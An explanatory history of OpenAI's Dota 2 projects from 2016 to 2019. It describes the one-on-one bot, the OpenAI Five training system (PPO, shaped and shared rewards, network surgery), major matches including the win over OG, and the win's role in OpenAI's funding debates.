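# OpenAI Five and the Dota 2 project, 2016 to 2019

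## Why did OpenAI choose Dota 2, and how did its first bot beat professionals?

OpenAI Five was a computer program that played the team video game Dota 2. OpenAI, then a nonprofit AI laboratory in San Francisco, developed it between late 2016 and April 2019, when it beat the reigning world champions, OG, in two straight games. OpenAI started with a much smaller project, a bot for one-on-one matches. In August 2017 that bot beat several of the best players in the world, but it also lost to amateurs on the day of its most famous win.

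Valve released Dota 2 in 2013. Two teams of five players defend bases in opposite corners of a square map, and a team wins by destroying the "ancient", a building in the other team's base. Each player controls one hero, a character chosen from more than a hundred with different abilities. Streams of weak computer-controlled fighters called creeps walk toward the enemy base. A player who lands the killing blow (a "last hit") on an enemy creep earns gold, which buys items that make the hero stronger. Each team sees only the ground near its own units and buildings, and fog covers the rest of the map.

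OpenAI trained the bot by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which a program acts, receives a number called the reward, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that led to more reward. Training adjusts the policy, which *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) defines as a function from the history of observations to a probability distribution over actions. The bot's policy was a neural network. The bot trained against current and earlier copies of itself, a method called self-play, so its opponents improved as it did.

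### Why this game

On paper Dota 2 was a bad fit for the methods of 2016. It runs at 30 frames per second for about 45 minutes, so an agent that acts on every fourth frame makes about 20,000 decisions in a game, against roughly 80 moves in chess and 150 in Go. If a choice in minute five decides a fight in minute thirty, the learning algorithm has to connect the two across thousands of steps. At an average step, the agent that Berner and colleagues built chose among 8,000 to 80,000 actions, depending on the hero. Chess offers around 35 legal moves and Go around 250. (The Dota figure depends on how one counts: OpenAI (2018) gave about 1,000 valid actions per step, leaving out the choice of exact positions on the ground.)

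Dota 2 also hides much of the map from players under a "fog of war". AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, combined reinforcement learning with a search through possible future moves. Such a search is much harder in Dota because of the hidden information, and because the game's rules take milliseconds to compute for each frame, compared with nanoseconds in a chess or Go engine.

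Most researchers, including OpenAI's, thought that such long games would require fundamentally new algorithms, such as hierarchical reinforcement learning, in which one part of the system sets subgoals for another. The machine learning researcher Alex Irpan still thought so when the one-on-one bot appeared, writing in *Emergency Post Because OpenAI Just Revealed Their Dota 2 1v1 Bot* that current approaches could solve neither StarCraft nor Dota 2. He also wrote that the best games for research are the ones that force people to invent something, a standard that made Dota's difficulty a reason to choose it.

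OpenAI chose among hard games for more practical reasons. In Y Combinator's *Building Dota Bots That Beat Pros* (2017), a podcast interview, OpenAI's chief technology officer Greg Brockman described going down the list of the most popular games on Twitch, the streaming site. League of Legends was at the top, but it did not run on Linux and had no programming interface. Dota 2 was the first game on the list with both, and it had a community that already knew how to extract data from recorded matches. Playing against its professionals would also give OpenAI a clear test of success. The team settled on Dota 2 in November 2016 and started work in late December, the same month Valve happened to release an interface specifically for bots.

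### From scripted rules to the main stage

Brockman and Rafał Józefowicz began the project. Brockman worked on getting the game to run in the cloud, where it would not start on a machine without a monitor until the team configured the machines to simulate one. Józefowicz, who had played only three or four games of Dota but watched more than 1,000 hours of it, spent about three months writing a scripted bot, a program of hand-written rules. On an empty lane, it could collect 70 of a possible 101 last hits in ten minutes, but it still lost to reasonable human players. Their colleague Jakub Pachocki then trained a bot by reinforcement learning, and after a week or two of work it beat the scripted one.

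The bot's first learning task was to "kite" an enemy hero on a small circular island, which meant hitting it repeatedly from a distance while backing away from its blows. By March 2017 the agent could beat scripted opponents at this, but it did badly against people. OpenAI researcher Jonathan Raiman told the technology site Synced that humans moved along paths that had never come up in training (*OpenAI's Long Pursuit of Dota 2 Mastery*).

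The team made training more varied by randomising the units' health, speed and starting level, and by sometimes stopping a hero from walking. The policy could no longer rely on a narrow routine that worked against one predictable enemy, and it began to beat humans. Some months later, a test player was consistently beating the one-on-one bot. He started to lose after OpenAI increased the randomisation.

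OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) tracks the bot's progress by the ratings of its human testers. On 8 May, a tester rated 1,500, below 85% of players, said he was improving faster than the bot. The bot beat him in early June. By 30 June it was winning most games against a tester rated 3,000, slightly above the median, and on 8 July it barely won its first game against a semi-professional rated 7,500, above 99.99% of players. The International, the annual world championship, took place in Seattle a month later.

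| Date (2017) | Opponent | Result for the bot |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Blitz, a former professional | Won 3–0 |
| 7 August | Pajkatt, a professional | Won 2–1 |
| 7 August | CC&C, a professional | Won 3–0 |
| 9 August | Arteezy, a top professional | Won 10–0 |
| 10 August | SumaiL, a top one-on-one player | Won 6–0; the previous day's version lost 1–2 |
| 11 August | Dendi, a former world champion | Won 2–0 |

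The bot changed almost daily during that week. Pajkatt won his game by buying a magic wand early. The wand stores charges when an enemy casts abilities nearby and can then heal its owner. The bot was good at predicting who would win a fight, but it misjudged this one because no copy of it had ever bought an early wand. The team added that purchase to the list from which training games drew their items, spent the night modifying the running experiment, and restarted it at eleven the next morning. By Thursday, SumaiL noticed the bot casting its attacks from outside his field of view. The developers then learned that a wand gains no charge from abilities its owner cannot see being cast.

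On Wednesday, three hours before Arteezy was due, the newest version took needless damage at the start of every game. The semi-professional tester said it was broken and ran in to show how easy it was to kill, but he lost five times before he found a way to beat it. In training, taking damage had baited other copies of the bot, which attacked whenever their opponent looked weak, but it was a bad opening against a careful player. As a stopgap, the engineers used Monday's bot for the first wave of creeps and the new one afterwards, finishing the change twenty minutes before the match. A few more hours of self-play removed the habit, because copies that ignored the bait did better.

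On Friday evening the bot played Dendi on the main stage. It won the first game in under ten minutes, and Dendi gave up a few minutes into the second. OpenAI's announcement that day, *Dota 2* (2017), described the bot as undefeated that week against many top professionals, including SumaiL. That is true only if each day's bot is counted as a separate player. Szymon Sidor, a researcher on the team, admitted in the podcast that a version good enough for one day's opponent was often not good enough for the next day's.

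### How narrow the match was

Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder and its largest donor, celebrated on Twitter by calling esports "vastly more complex" than chess and Go, as Morris (2017) reported in Fortune. The comparison fits the full game much better than the match Dendi lost. In that match, each side had one player, and both played Shadow Fiend, a hero whose attacks reward exact timing and placement. Two kills or one destroyed tower won the game. The bot observed the game ten times per second, so a ten-minute game came to about 6,000 steps. PC Gamer's *Elon Musk heralds the future of AI* correctly pointed out that the bot could play only this kind of game and that it received data such as distances directly from the bot interface. OpenAI replied, also correctly, that these were standard tournament rules for one-on-one play and that nothing had been simplified for the bot.

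A better complaint is that the bot reacted too quickly. It issued commands about as often as a person does, but it responded in 67 milliseconds. OpenAI later conceded that even 80 milliseconds is faster than humans react, and that the advantage matters most in one-on-one play.

People also contributed more than the announcement's phrase "learned the game from scratch by self-play" might suggest. They chose a few dozen permitted sequences of item purchases and picked one for the matches. They gave the bot a shaped reward, which adds points for intermediate results such as last hits and health to the reward for winning. They also separately trained the creep block, in which a hero walks in front of its own creeps to slow them down before the opponent appears. Brockman recalled in the podcast that he had first taught a network to creep block by copying recorded human games, and that a colleague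 then refined it with reinforcement learning. His account implies that this network played in Seattle. If so, the announcement's statement that the bot used no imitation learning is not true of the opening seconds. The separate training was not strictly necessary, though, because a two-against-two model that a team member left running over his vacation later learned to creep block with no special reward for it.

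For the main network, training ran on 60,000 CPU cores and 256 GPUs, which produced roughly 300 years of play per day.

The bot had practiced only against copies of itself, and the audience at The International soon found strategies it couldn't handle. Valve offered 50 rare Shadow Fiend costumes to people who could beat the bot, and Dot Esports reported that non-professionals had claimed all of them by the end of the day. OpenAI counted more than 1,000 games at its public event, so the crowd probably lost most of the time, but three approaches worked. The first was to lure the bot's creeps away as soon as they appeared and lead them around the map, dozens at a time, until the bot's undefended tower fell. A winner quoted by htxt said the general strategy was to take the first tower. The second was to buy two cheap items that gave a speed advantage at the very start, use it to get a quick kill,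 and then get one more. The third, which took real skill, was to land three to five of Shadow Fiend's area attacks in quick succession before either hero had gained a level.

OpenAI thought it had solved this problem. On 12 July its co-founder Ilya Sutskever told Musk in an email, later released by OpenAI (2024), that people could exploit the bot "by playing weirdly". Eight days later he wrote that unconventional strategies no longer beat it, in a message included in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation of court exhibits and published correspondence. The testers had presumably run out of tricks, but the crowd in Seattle had more. In self-play, the bot practices only against what its copies happen to do, and no copy had reason to lead creeps around the map.

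Players could also learn to beat the bot at its own style, but this took a long time. By November, one professional who had played it hundreds of times was winning 20 to 30% of his games against it. Sidor said that this player had found no trick and had become nearly as good as the bot at what it did.

The day after the Dendi match, Irpan guessed that OpenAI had used a shaped reward, because learning from wins and losses alone seemed to him barely possible. OpenAI did train a bot that received reward only for the final result. It learned about ten times more slowly and stalled for a while partway through, but it reached semi-professional strength. Its TrueSkill rating, which is computed from game results, was 70, compared with 90 for the best one-on-one bot. It trained on only 4,500 CPU cores and 16 GPUs, so the gap in final strength doesn't cleanly measure the effect of shaping. Still, in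 the one-on-one game, shaping seems mainly to have sped up learning rather than made it possible.

### What the win changed inside OpenAI

The published emails show that OpenAI's leaders were worried about computing power well before Seattle. On 12 June 2017 Sutskever wrote to Musk that every Dota experiment already used more than 1,000 cores, that the five-on-five game would need experiments at least ten times larger, and that OpenAI needed ten times as many GPUs within one or two months. Musk replied the next morning that they should find the cheapest way to make sure computing power was "not a constraint". A month later Sutskever proposed going from 600 GPUs to 5,000, which would cost up to $12 million for equipment and another $5–6 million to run over the year. Under his proposal, spending would grow exponentially after that.

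Brockman later described the experience behind those requests in court. According to The Verge's *Brockman talks Dota 2* (2026), he said that Pachocki's first bot trained on 16 CPU cores, and that the team doubled the cores every week and got a bot twice as good each time. It is unclear how "twice as good" was measured, and OpenAI's 2017 account credits new features and better algorithms as well as scale. His testimony is good evidence of what the team came to believe, but weaker evidence of why the bot improved.

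Even before the win, questions about money had led OpenAI's founders to reconsider what kind of organisation it should be. On 13 July Brockman reported after a conversation with Musk that Musk thought a nonprofit might no longer be the right structure. Brockman and Sutskever agreed. Sutskever's update of 20 July listed "Designing the for-profit structure" among the coming tasks. On the night of the Dendi match, Musk wrote to the other founders, "Time to make the next step for OpenAI. This is the triggering event."

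Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, accusing it of abandoning its charitable mission, and the founders' testimony at the 2026 trial gave the match a larger role in OpenAI's history. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, recalled Musk saying immediately after the win that they had to get more serious and find far more capital, according to AM 870 The Answer's *Could anything but profit steer AI?* (2026), an Associated Press report. Sutskever described the victory as the beginning of the discussion about a for-profit company, according to the same report. TechCrunch's *How Elon Musk left OpenAI, according to Greg Brockman* reports that Brockman testified that the win convinced everyone at OpenAI that computing power was the key resource and that donations would not pay for enough of it. The jury never weighed these accounts against each other, because it found that Musk had filed too late, as Axios'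 *In Musk v. Altman trial, the entire AI industry lost* (2026) reported.

The emails show that the founders had been discussing a for-profit company for at least a month before the match, so the win did not start the talks. The dates fit well with the idea that it turned the discussion into a negotiation. The negotiation lasted six weeks and collapsed in September over Musk's demand for control, which left OpenAI a nonprofit with an expensive research plan. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) reproduces Brockman's private notes from 6 November, in which he estimated that OpenAI would need no more than $150 million for 2018. He wrote "after robot hand and 5v5, totally diff world," placing his hopes in two results still to come, a robot hand and the full team game.

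## How did OpenAI Five learn to play as a team?

OpenAI trained OpenAI Five in much the same way as the one-on-one bot, but with far more machines and a reward that teammates partly shared. Training began with random parameters, and OpenAI reported in June 2018 that the heroes walked aimlessly around the map in the first games. After several hours they were collecting gold along the lanes, the three paths that connect the two bases, and after several days they were moving between lanes to gain an advantage. Later, all five heroes began attacking together.

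### One training cycle

OpenAI trained OpenAI Five on Rapid, a platform it had built for reinforcement learning on thousands of machines and also used to train a robot hand. Berner and colleagues describe a training loop that starts with machines running the games. These machines had between 80,000 and 172,800 CPUs over the life of the project. They ran Dota at about half its normal speed because each machine could then handle slightly more than twice as many games at once.

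The latest policy played against itself in 80% of games and against an older version in the other 20%. A policy trained only against its immediate predecessor can forget how to handle old strategies, a problem OpenAI called "strategy collapse". Each stored version had a score that set how often it appeared as an opponent. The score fell when the current policy beat that version and stayed the same when the current policy lost, so opponents that were still hard to beat came up more often.

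On every fourth frame, the game machines sent each hero's observations to a pool of GPUs, which ran the policy and drew an action from its probabilities. After 256 such steps, or 34 seconds of play, the game machines sent a record of them to a separate pool of 480 to 1,536 GPUs, called the optimizers. Each optimizer picked 120 short sequences at random from its store of recent play and computed how the parameters should change. The system averaged these changes across all the optimizers before applying them. The largest updates used 2.9 million time steps each.

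The optimizers published a new version of the parameters after every 32 updates, and the GPUs that computed actions fetched the newest version about once a minute. A training game could take two hours, so the policy was replaced many times during a single game.

### Five copies of one network

The final network had about 159 million parameters. At each step it received about 16,000 values, such as the health and position of up to 189 in-game units. These values came directly from the game's software, because drawing the screen in every training game would have taken many times more computation. The first layers condensed the values into a single list of numbers and fed it to an LSTM, a kind of network with a memory that it updates at each step. The LSTM had 4,096 units and held 84% of the parameters.

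The network used the LSTM's state to choose a basic action, such as moving, attacking or casting a spell, and then, if the action needed one, a target unit or one of 81 positions on a small grid. It also produced an estimate of future reward, called the value function, which only the training process used.

Five copies of this network each played one hero. The copies had identical parameters but separate memories, and each received a label for its hero. Their other inputs were nearly the same, because teammates in Dota share everything they see. In the June 2018 version, the copies had no channel for sending each other messages.

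That surprised Irpan (2018), who had expected that each agent would at least need to be told what the others had just done. On reflection he found it less strange, because a hero's teammates are always visible to it and a network can work out their actions from what changed. If a teammate has lost mana, the resource that spells consume, and one of its spells is recharging, it must have just cast that spell. The final network also took the largest value across the five copies for a quarter of the condensed inputs, which let information specific to one hero reach the others. The inputs that differed between copies included each hero's own previous action, so the agents may have received some of the information Irpan had expected them to need. OpenAI never tested whether this sharing mattered.

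### How PPO changed the policy

The optimizers used Proximal Policy Optimization, or PPO, an algorithm that Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, had introduced a year earlier. It starts from the advantage, $A_t$, which measures how much better things went after an action than the value function had predicted. It then compares the probability of that action under the new parameters with its probability under the policy that collected the data:

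$$w_t = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

Here $a_t$ is the action and $s_t$ is the situation. PPO adjusts the parameters to raise the average, over the batch, of

$$\min\big(w_t A_t,\ \text{clip}(w_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_t\big)$$

OpenAI Five used $\epsilon = 0.2$, so "clip" replaces any ratio above 1.2 with 1.2 and any ratio below 0.8 with 0.8. Suppose the old policy attacked with a probability of 10% and the attack went better than predicted. Raising the probability to 12% improves the objective for this example, but raising it further does not. If the attack went worse than predicted, lowering the probability helps only down to 8%. The minimum in the formula keeps the full ratio when an update has moved the probability in the wrong direction. If the probability of the bad attack rose to 15%, for example, the objective would use a ratio of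 1.5 instead of 1.2, which makes the penalty larger.

Without such a limit, one batch of games can change the policy so much that it plays badly, and it then has only bad games to learn from. Schulman and colleagues compared versions of the objective on seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. The average score was 0.82 with $\epsilon = 0.2$ and −0.39 with no limit, which is worse than a random policy.

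The full objective has two more terms. One trains the value function to predict reward accurately, and the other is a small bonus for keeping the action probabilities spread out, so that the agent keeps trying different actions. OpenAI reduced the weight of this bonus to a tenth of its initial value during training. The team had considered other methods, including Q-learning and evolutionary strategies, but PPO was the first to make progress.

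### A reward that teammates share

Winning is a sparse signal in such a long game, so OpenAI again used a shaped reward. The team wrote the list once, at the start of the project, from its own knowledge of the game, and made only minor changes afterwards. These are some of the entries:

| Event | Reward | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying a barracks in the enemy base | 6 | Every hero on the team |
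| Destroying a first-tier tower | 2.25 | Every hero on the team |
| Gaining one unit of gold | 0.006 | The hero |
| Gaining one point of experience | 0.002 | The hero |
| Dying | −1 | The hero |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | The hero |
| Landing a last hit | −0.16 | The hero |

The last two entries are negative to reduce the total reward for a kill or a last hit, because each also brought gold and experience, which already earned a large reward.

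Heroes grow much stronger during a game and collect rewards faster, so late events would have dominated the learning. OpenAI therefore multiplied every reward except the one for winning by 0.6 for each ten minutes played. After half an hour, the reward for a tower had fallen from 2.25 to 0.49, while the reward for a win was still 5. OpenAI also subtracted the enemy team's average reward from each hero's reward, so that equal gains cancelled out. Otherwise, two copies of the same policy could both have done well by leaving each other alone to gather gold.

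None of this makes a hero care what happens to its teammates. That was the job of a setting called team spirit, written $\tau$, which ranges from 0 to 1. If hero $i$ earns $\rho_i$ and the team's average is $\bar\rho$, the hero receives

$$r_i = (1-\tau)\,\rho_i + \tau\,\bar\rho$$

If one hero earns a reward of 1 and the other four earn nothing, the average is 0.2. With a team spirit of 0.3, the first hero receives 0.7 + 0.06 = 0.76 and each of the others receives 0.06, so the total is still 1. With a team spirit of 1, all five receive 0.2, and when a hero dies for its team, its teammates bear four fifths of the penalty.

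The goal was always a team spirit of 1, where heroes share rewards fully, since teams win or lose together. But full sharing makes early learning noisy. If one hero kills an enemy while another wanders on the far side of the map, both get the same reward, so training also reinforces the wandering, and such errors take many games to average out. When Berner and colleagues compared settings early in training, a team spirit of 0 was fastest up to a TrueSkill rating of about 125, and 0.5 was fastest at 150 and 175. OpenAI Five's own setting rose from 0.3 to 1. The experiments stopped well short of the final agent's rating of 254, so they did not test whether 1 was best at the end. The professional commentator Blitz, who had lost to the one-on-one bot in 2017, said after encountering the June 2018 version that it felt like "five selfless players that know a good general strategy."

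Sometimes the heroes cooperated too much. At one stage all five stayed together in a single lane and fought whoever came, which brought quick rewards but gave up the gold in the other lanes. OpenAI responded by assigning heroes to random lanes at the start of training games and penalising them for leaving. It later tested this change and found that it had made little difference.

To test how much of this hand-written reward was necessary, OpenAI ran a small experiment on the five-hero game in which it rewarded the agent only for the result. The agent learned much more slowly than one with the shaped reward, but it reached a TrueSkill of 155, compared with 100 for a scripted bot. A gap of about 8.3 points on this scale means winning 80% of games, so a 55-point gap implies winning almost every game. The agent played the opening less effectively but learned to coordinate fights near the end,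 when the reward was closest. As in the one-on-one game, shaping greatly sped up learning but was not needed to get it started. It is unknown whether the result alone could have produced a professional-level team, because this agent was still about 100 points below the version that beat OG.

### Planning minutes ahead

Like most reinforcement learning systems, OpenAI Five counted later rewards for less than immediate ones. Each further step into the future multiplies a reward's weight by a discount factor, $\gamma$, slightly below 1. The weights add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps, so if each step lasts $T$ seconds, the agent's time horizon is

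$$H = \frac{T}{1-\gamma}$$

A step in OpenAI Five lasted 0.133 seconds. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.9997$, the horizon is about 444 seconds, and a reward's weight halves about every five minutes. The longest half-life in the original PPO paper was half a second. In its main training run, OpenAI gradually raised the horizon from one minute to fourteen.

But the optimizers only saw 34 seconds of play at a time, and they adjusted the LSTM's memory over stretches of just 16 steps, or 2.1 seconds. The value function bridges the gap. For each step, the algorithm computes a surprise,

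$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

where $V$ is the value function's estimate. The advantage of an action is a weighted sum of the surprises that follow it, with weights that halve about every two seconds. When a tower falls, the estimates for the moments just before it go up. In later games, reaching one of those moments is itself a pleasant surprise, which raises the estimates for earlier moments, and so on back through the game. An action can then get credit for a tower that falls minutes later, as soon as it leads to a position from which towers tend to fall.

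To test whether long horizons helped, Berner and colleagues continued training a skilled agent, originally trained with a three-minute horizon, using different horizons. Longer horizons produced stronger agents, up to the longest they tried (six to twelve minutes), though the gains shrank at the longest horizons. This surprised Irpan most, since he had doubted that plain PPO would be enough.

There is also some evidence that the network planned ahead. Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019), in *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*, trained small additional networks to read the LSTM's state and predict what its hero would do next. These networks could often predict which building a team would attack 30 to 90 seconds in advance, and they improved as the agent trained. In the first game against OG, they predicted an attack on the middle towers 55 seconds before the team was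 about to complete it. In the second game, a predicted tower attack disappeared when an enemy hero arrived to defend the tower. This shows that the state held information about coming attacks, but it is weaker evidence that the agent had set itself a goal, since an observer who knows the game can also look at the position and guess where a team is heading.

### Why the data had to be fresh

Early in the project, the game machines played whole games before sending anything to the optimizers. The data could be hours old by then, and learning from it was often useless or harmful. Sending the data in 34-second pieces of play fixed most of this. But when Berner and colleagues held data back in a queue during small training runs, a delay of about eight parameter versions, or a few minutes, still slowed learning significantly.

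Reusing data hurt learning in a similar way. When the optimizers used each sample two or three times on average, learning took about twice as long. At about six times, the agent seemed to get stuck below a TrueSkill of 75, worse than the scripted bot. The researchers increased reuse by running fewer games, so part of the loss may have come from less varied play. The result is still striking because Schulman and colleagues designed PPO to make several passes over the same data. OpenAI aimed to use each sample about once and bought enough machines to generate new games fast enough.

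OpenAI could have removed the delay by making the optimizers wait for new games after each update. In a comparison, a system that waited learned about as much per update but took nearly three times as long to reach a TrueSkill of 150. It was therefore better to let both halves of the system run continuously and train on data a minute or two old.

### Changing the network without starting over

Valve updated Dota 2 about once every two weeks, and OpenAI kept adding heroes, items and observations. Each change could alter the size of the network or the meaning of its inputs. If OpenAI had trained a new network after each change, as is usual, the agent would never have caught up with the game, because reaching a high level from scratch took around two months.

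OpenAI instead used a method it called surgery to convert a trained network to a new format without losing skill. The simplest case is adding an input, such as the time until the next group of neutral creeps appears. A layer of the network multiplies its inputs $x$ by a table of weights $W$ to get $Wx$. Surgery adds a column of zeros to the table for the new input, so at first the input contributes nothing, whatever its value, and the converted network plays exactly as before. If the input is useful, training moves the weights away from zero.

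Other changes were harder. In August 2018, OpenAI doubled the LSTM from 2,048 to 4,096 units, increasing the network from about 44 million to 157 million parameters. Setting the new weights to zero would not have worked, because the new units would all have received the same updates and stayed identical. The team instead used small random weights, as large as it could make them without a visible loss of skill. OpenAI added new actions to the training games gradually. In an early attempt to let the network control "buyback", which lets a dead hero pay to return at once, every hero in every game suddenly misused it, and the policy began to adapt its whole strategy to that misuse. OpenAI then introduced the action in a small share of games and slowly increased that share.

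The team also used surgery to correct a design mistake. According to OpenAI, a single part of the network at first chose both where to walk and where to place a ward, an item that reveals the area around it. As a result, the heroes often dropped wards in the direction they were walking. The team duplicated that part, assigned one copy to each job, and let the copies diverge during training.

OpenAI performed more than twenty successful surgeries, including one for a new game version eight days before the match against OG. Deciding which weights to keep was slow manual work at first. Raiman, Zhang and Dennison automated it with a program that traces which inputs affect which weights (*Neural Network Surgery with Sets*, 2019). When they added 12 new inputs per hero to the network that had played OG, the program carried over 98.68% of the network's parameters and took about 38 seconds to trace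 the connections.

### A gap between reward and winning

Surgery could add inputs to the network but generally not remove them, so obsolete inputs accumulated. For example, early on, OpenAI picked the team spirit at random from four values in each game and indicated the choice to the network with a different set of 128 learned numbers for each value. It soon dropped the idea but had to leave one set permanently switched on.

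While debugging a failed surgery, a team member replaced those 128 numbers with zeros. The altered agent won about 55% of its games against the original. Random changes to the same numbers always made the agent worse, as expected in a highly trained network, and Berner and colleagues could not explain why setting them to zero helped. They attributed training's failure to find the improvement to the shaped reward, which stayed about the same.

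The reward table makes this plausible. Once the enemy team's reward is subtracted, a win is worth 5 and a loss −5, so raising the win rate from 50% to 55% adds only 0.5 to the average reward per game. A hero that collects 10,000 gold earns 60 from the gold alone, before any corrections. A small change in how gold is gathered can therefore easily hide a real improvement in winning. The shaped reward was a proxy for winning, and a policy could score nearly as high on it as training allowed while still having easy ways to win more often. The lost strength was modest, though, and nothing in the episode suggests that the agents increased their reward at the expense of winning.

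The version that beat amateur teams in June 2018 did so even though its training proxy had a serious bug, which imposed a large penalty for reaching level 25, then the highest level in the game. On an internet forum, jsevillamol cited this as evidence against the common worry that optimization magnifies small errors in a goal, but called it "hardly conclusive". That caution is right, because heroes reach level 25 only late in long games. OpenAI's matches at its internal event that month all ended within 32 minutes, so the penalty may rarely have applied.

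## How strong was OpenAI Five against human players?

In June 2018 OpenAI Five could beat good amateurs at a cut-down version of Dota 2. Ten months later it beat the world champions at something much closer to the real game, although it could still play only 17 of the 117 heroes. This is the record of its major matches, as Berner and colleagues list them:

| Date | Opponent | Result for OpenAI Five | Main conditions |
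|---|---|---|---|
| 6 June 2018 | OpenAI employees | Won 2–0 | Same heroes on both sides, several couriers, no invisibility |
| 6 June 2018 | Audience team | Won 2–0 | As above |
| 5 August 2018 | Commentators and former professionals | Won 2–1 | Hero draft (audience chose the bots' heroes in game 3), several couriers |
| 9 August 2018 | Team Secret (private) | Lost 1–2 | Hero draft, several couriers |
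| 22 August 2018 | paiN Gaming | Lost in 52 minutes | Preset heroes, one courier |
| 23 August 2018 | Chinese veterans | Lost in 46 minutes | Preset heroes, one courier |
| 5 October 2018 | Team Lithium (private) | Won 3–0 | Preset heroes twice, draft once |
| 16 January 2019 | SG Esports (private) | Won 4–0 | Preset heroes, draft, same heroes twice |
| 1 February 2019 | Alliance (private) | Won 3–0 | Hero draft |
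| 13 April 2019 | OG | Won 2–0 | Hero draft |

A courier is a unit that carries items from the shop to the heroes. Normally a team shared one, and enemies could kill it. In OpenAI's matches until mid-August 2018, every hero had its own invulnerable courier, which changed the game a good deal.

The June opponents were modest. The employees ranked slightly below the median player, and the audience team had never played together. OpenAI also arranged informal games against two teams that did train together, one amateur and one semi-professional. It expected to lose badly, but the bots won two of the first three games against each. These games, however, left out wards and Roshan, which are both central to professional play. Roshan is a powerful monster that teams kill for an item that revives a fallen hero.

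### Choosing the heroes

OpenAI called its match of 5 August the Benchmark. The human team ranked in the 99.95th percentile of players, and four of its five members had played professionally. By then OpenAI Five could play 18 heroes and could draft, which means taking turns with the opposing team to choose heroes. Drafting is hard because some heroes work well together and others are strong against particular enemies.

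OpenAI Five chose its heroes with a drafting system that the team built in a week. OpenAI never trained the network to draft, but the network already had an output that estimated its chance of winning. The team fed it the opening moment of a game for each of the 11 million possible match-ups. A search program then picked the hero that left the bots best off, assuming that the opponents would make their best possible replies.

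After the draft for the first game, the bots' estimated chance of winning was 95%, although the match-up looked about even to human observers. OpenAI (2018) reported that the bots won that game in under 22 minutes and the second, which began with an estimate of 76.2%, in about 25. For the third game, the audience deliberately gave the bots a bad line-up. Their estimated chance of winning started at 2.9% and rose to 17% at one point, but they lost.

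The network learned these estimates from games between copies of itself, so they apply to matches between equally good players. The humans chose from a small pool of heroes, under courier rules that no professional used. A good part of OpenAI Five's advantage may therefore have come from having learned which heroes were strong in this version of the game.

### How it lost in 2018

Four days after the Benchmark, Team Secret, a leading professional team, lost to the bots in 17 minutes and then won two long games. These results fit the style of play that Berner and colleagues describe. At that stage OpenAI Five looked for large group fights early and could finish the game in less than 20 minutes if it won them, but if the enemy avoided the fights and collected gold, the bots fell behind and could not recover. The extra couriers supported this style by repeatedly bringing healing items to heroes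 who would otherwise have had to retreat.

The two public losses came at The International in Vancouver. One was to paiN Gaming, one of the 18 teams in the tournament, which had already been eliminated. Raiman told Synced (*Revenge of the Nerds! Humans Beat Bots at Dota 2 International*, 2018) that most of the OpenAI team had put the bots' chances of winning at only 30 to 40%. The bots won most of the fights against paiN and killed more heroes, 45 to 41. They were also slightly richer in the middle of the game, but they failed to press this advantage and kept losing towers. Synced also criticised their wards and items, though OpenAI's scripts chose the items.

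The next day, OpenAI Five played five Chinese veterans. The bots led 9–4 in kills early on, and the teams were about even after 23 minutes, according to The Register's *Game over, machines* (2018). But one human player was gathering gold to build up one powerful hero while his four teammates kept the bots busy. The bots did little to stop him, and late in the game his hero helped defeat them. In a Verge article reproduced in techyes' *OpenAI's Dota 2 defeat is still a win for artificial intelligence*, the games researcher Mike Cook called this a natural style for humans but "extreme long-term planning" for bots.

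OpenAI had changed a lot at the last minute. It added a new version of Dota to training on 17 August, five days before the first match, and the single courier on the 18th. The team also adjusted the learning rate by hand, hoping for a sudden improvement, and Berner and colleagues later listed the manual adjustments among the project's "bloopers". After the first loss, the engineers reduced the rewards for kills and gold so that winning would count for more, but this change had at most a day to take effect.

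According to OpenAI's *The International 2018 results*, the bots had a good chance of winning for the first 20 to 35 minutes of both games. But Brockman conceded that the network's win estimates were unreliable at the time because the team had probably stopped training that output. OpenAI did not blame the courier change for the losses, and said that the system needed more training, less scripting and bug fixes. The bots had already lost two long games to Team Secret while they still had all their couriers, which supports this view. In October they beat Team Lithium twice with the preset heroes from Vancouver and a single courier, so they could beat professionals under those conditions. The rushed changes may still have made the August losses more likely.

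### The match against OG

OG had won The International two days after the Chinese veterans beat the bots, but it had struggled since. Irpan (2019), in *OpenAI Finals*, cited a ranking that placed OG about 11th in the world by April. He doubted that this mattered much, because OpenAI Five had beaten other professional teams too and could probably have reached the top teams' level with more training. The agent had improved since Vancouver, winning 99.9% of its games against the version that had played there.

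By its own estimates, OpenAI Five gained a clear lead over OG during the draft of the first game, before play began. It estimated its chance of winning at 52.8% when the draft started. OG's first choice of hero raised that estimate to 65.1%, and OG's next two choices raised it further. The drafting program rated OG's last two choices as the best available.

About five minutes into the game, OG quickly killed three of the bots' heroes, and the estimate fell. At around 18 minutes, the bots killed three of OG's heroes in a row and gathered in the middle lane. The estimate reached 95%, though most people watching thought the game was even. The bots won their next big fight and pushed into OG's base, but they needed another 20 minutes to finish. The second game lasted 21 minutes.

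Since the summer, OpenAI Five had started giving more of the gold to its strongest heroes, as human teams do, and avoiding fights when it was behind. It still moved heroes around the map much more often than people did. It also attacked with badly wounded heroes when the risk was worth it, and readily used its most powerful abilities, which humans tend to save. Irpan noted that it sometimes spent gold to revive dead heroes early in the game. He couldn't tell whether this was a good idea that professionals had missed or just odd play that didn't stop the bot from winning.

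After OG lost both games of the match, team member Johan "N0tail" Sundstein was sure OG could win at least one game out of five. He said that in 50 games they would start winning "very very reliably". He thought the bots had exploitable flaws in how they handled vision, meaning what each team can see of the map. OpenAI tested a similar prediction the following week.

### Four days against the public

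From 18 to 21 April, OpenAI let anyone play OpenAI Five online in an event called the Arena. It wanted to know whether people could find reliable ways to beat the bots, as the crowd in Seattle had done with the one-on-one bot. In total, 3,193 teams played 7,257 competitive games, and 29 of those teams won a combined 42 games.
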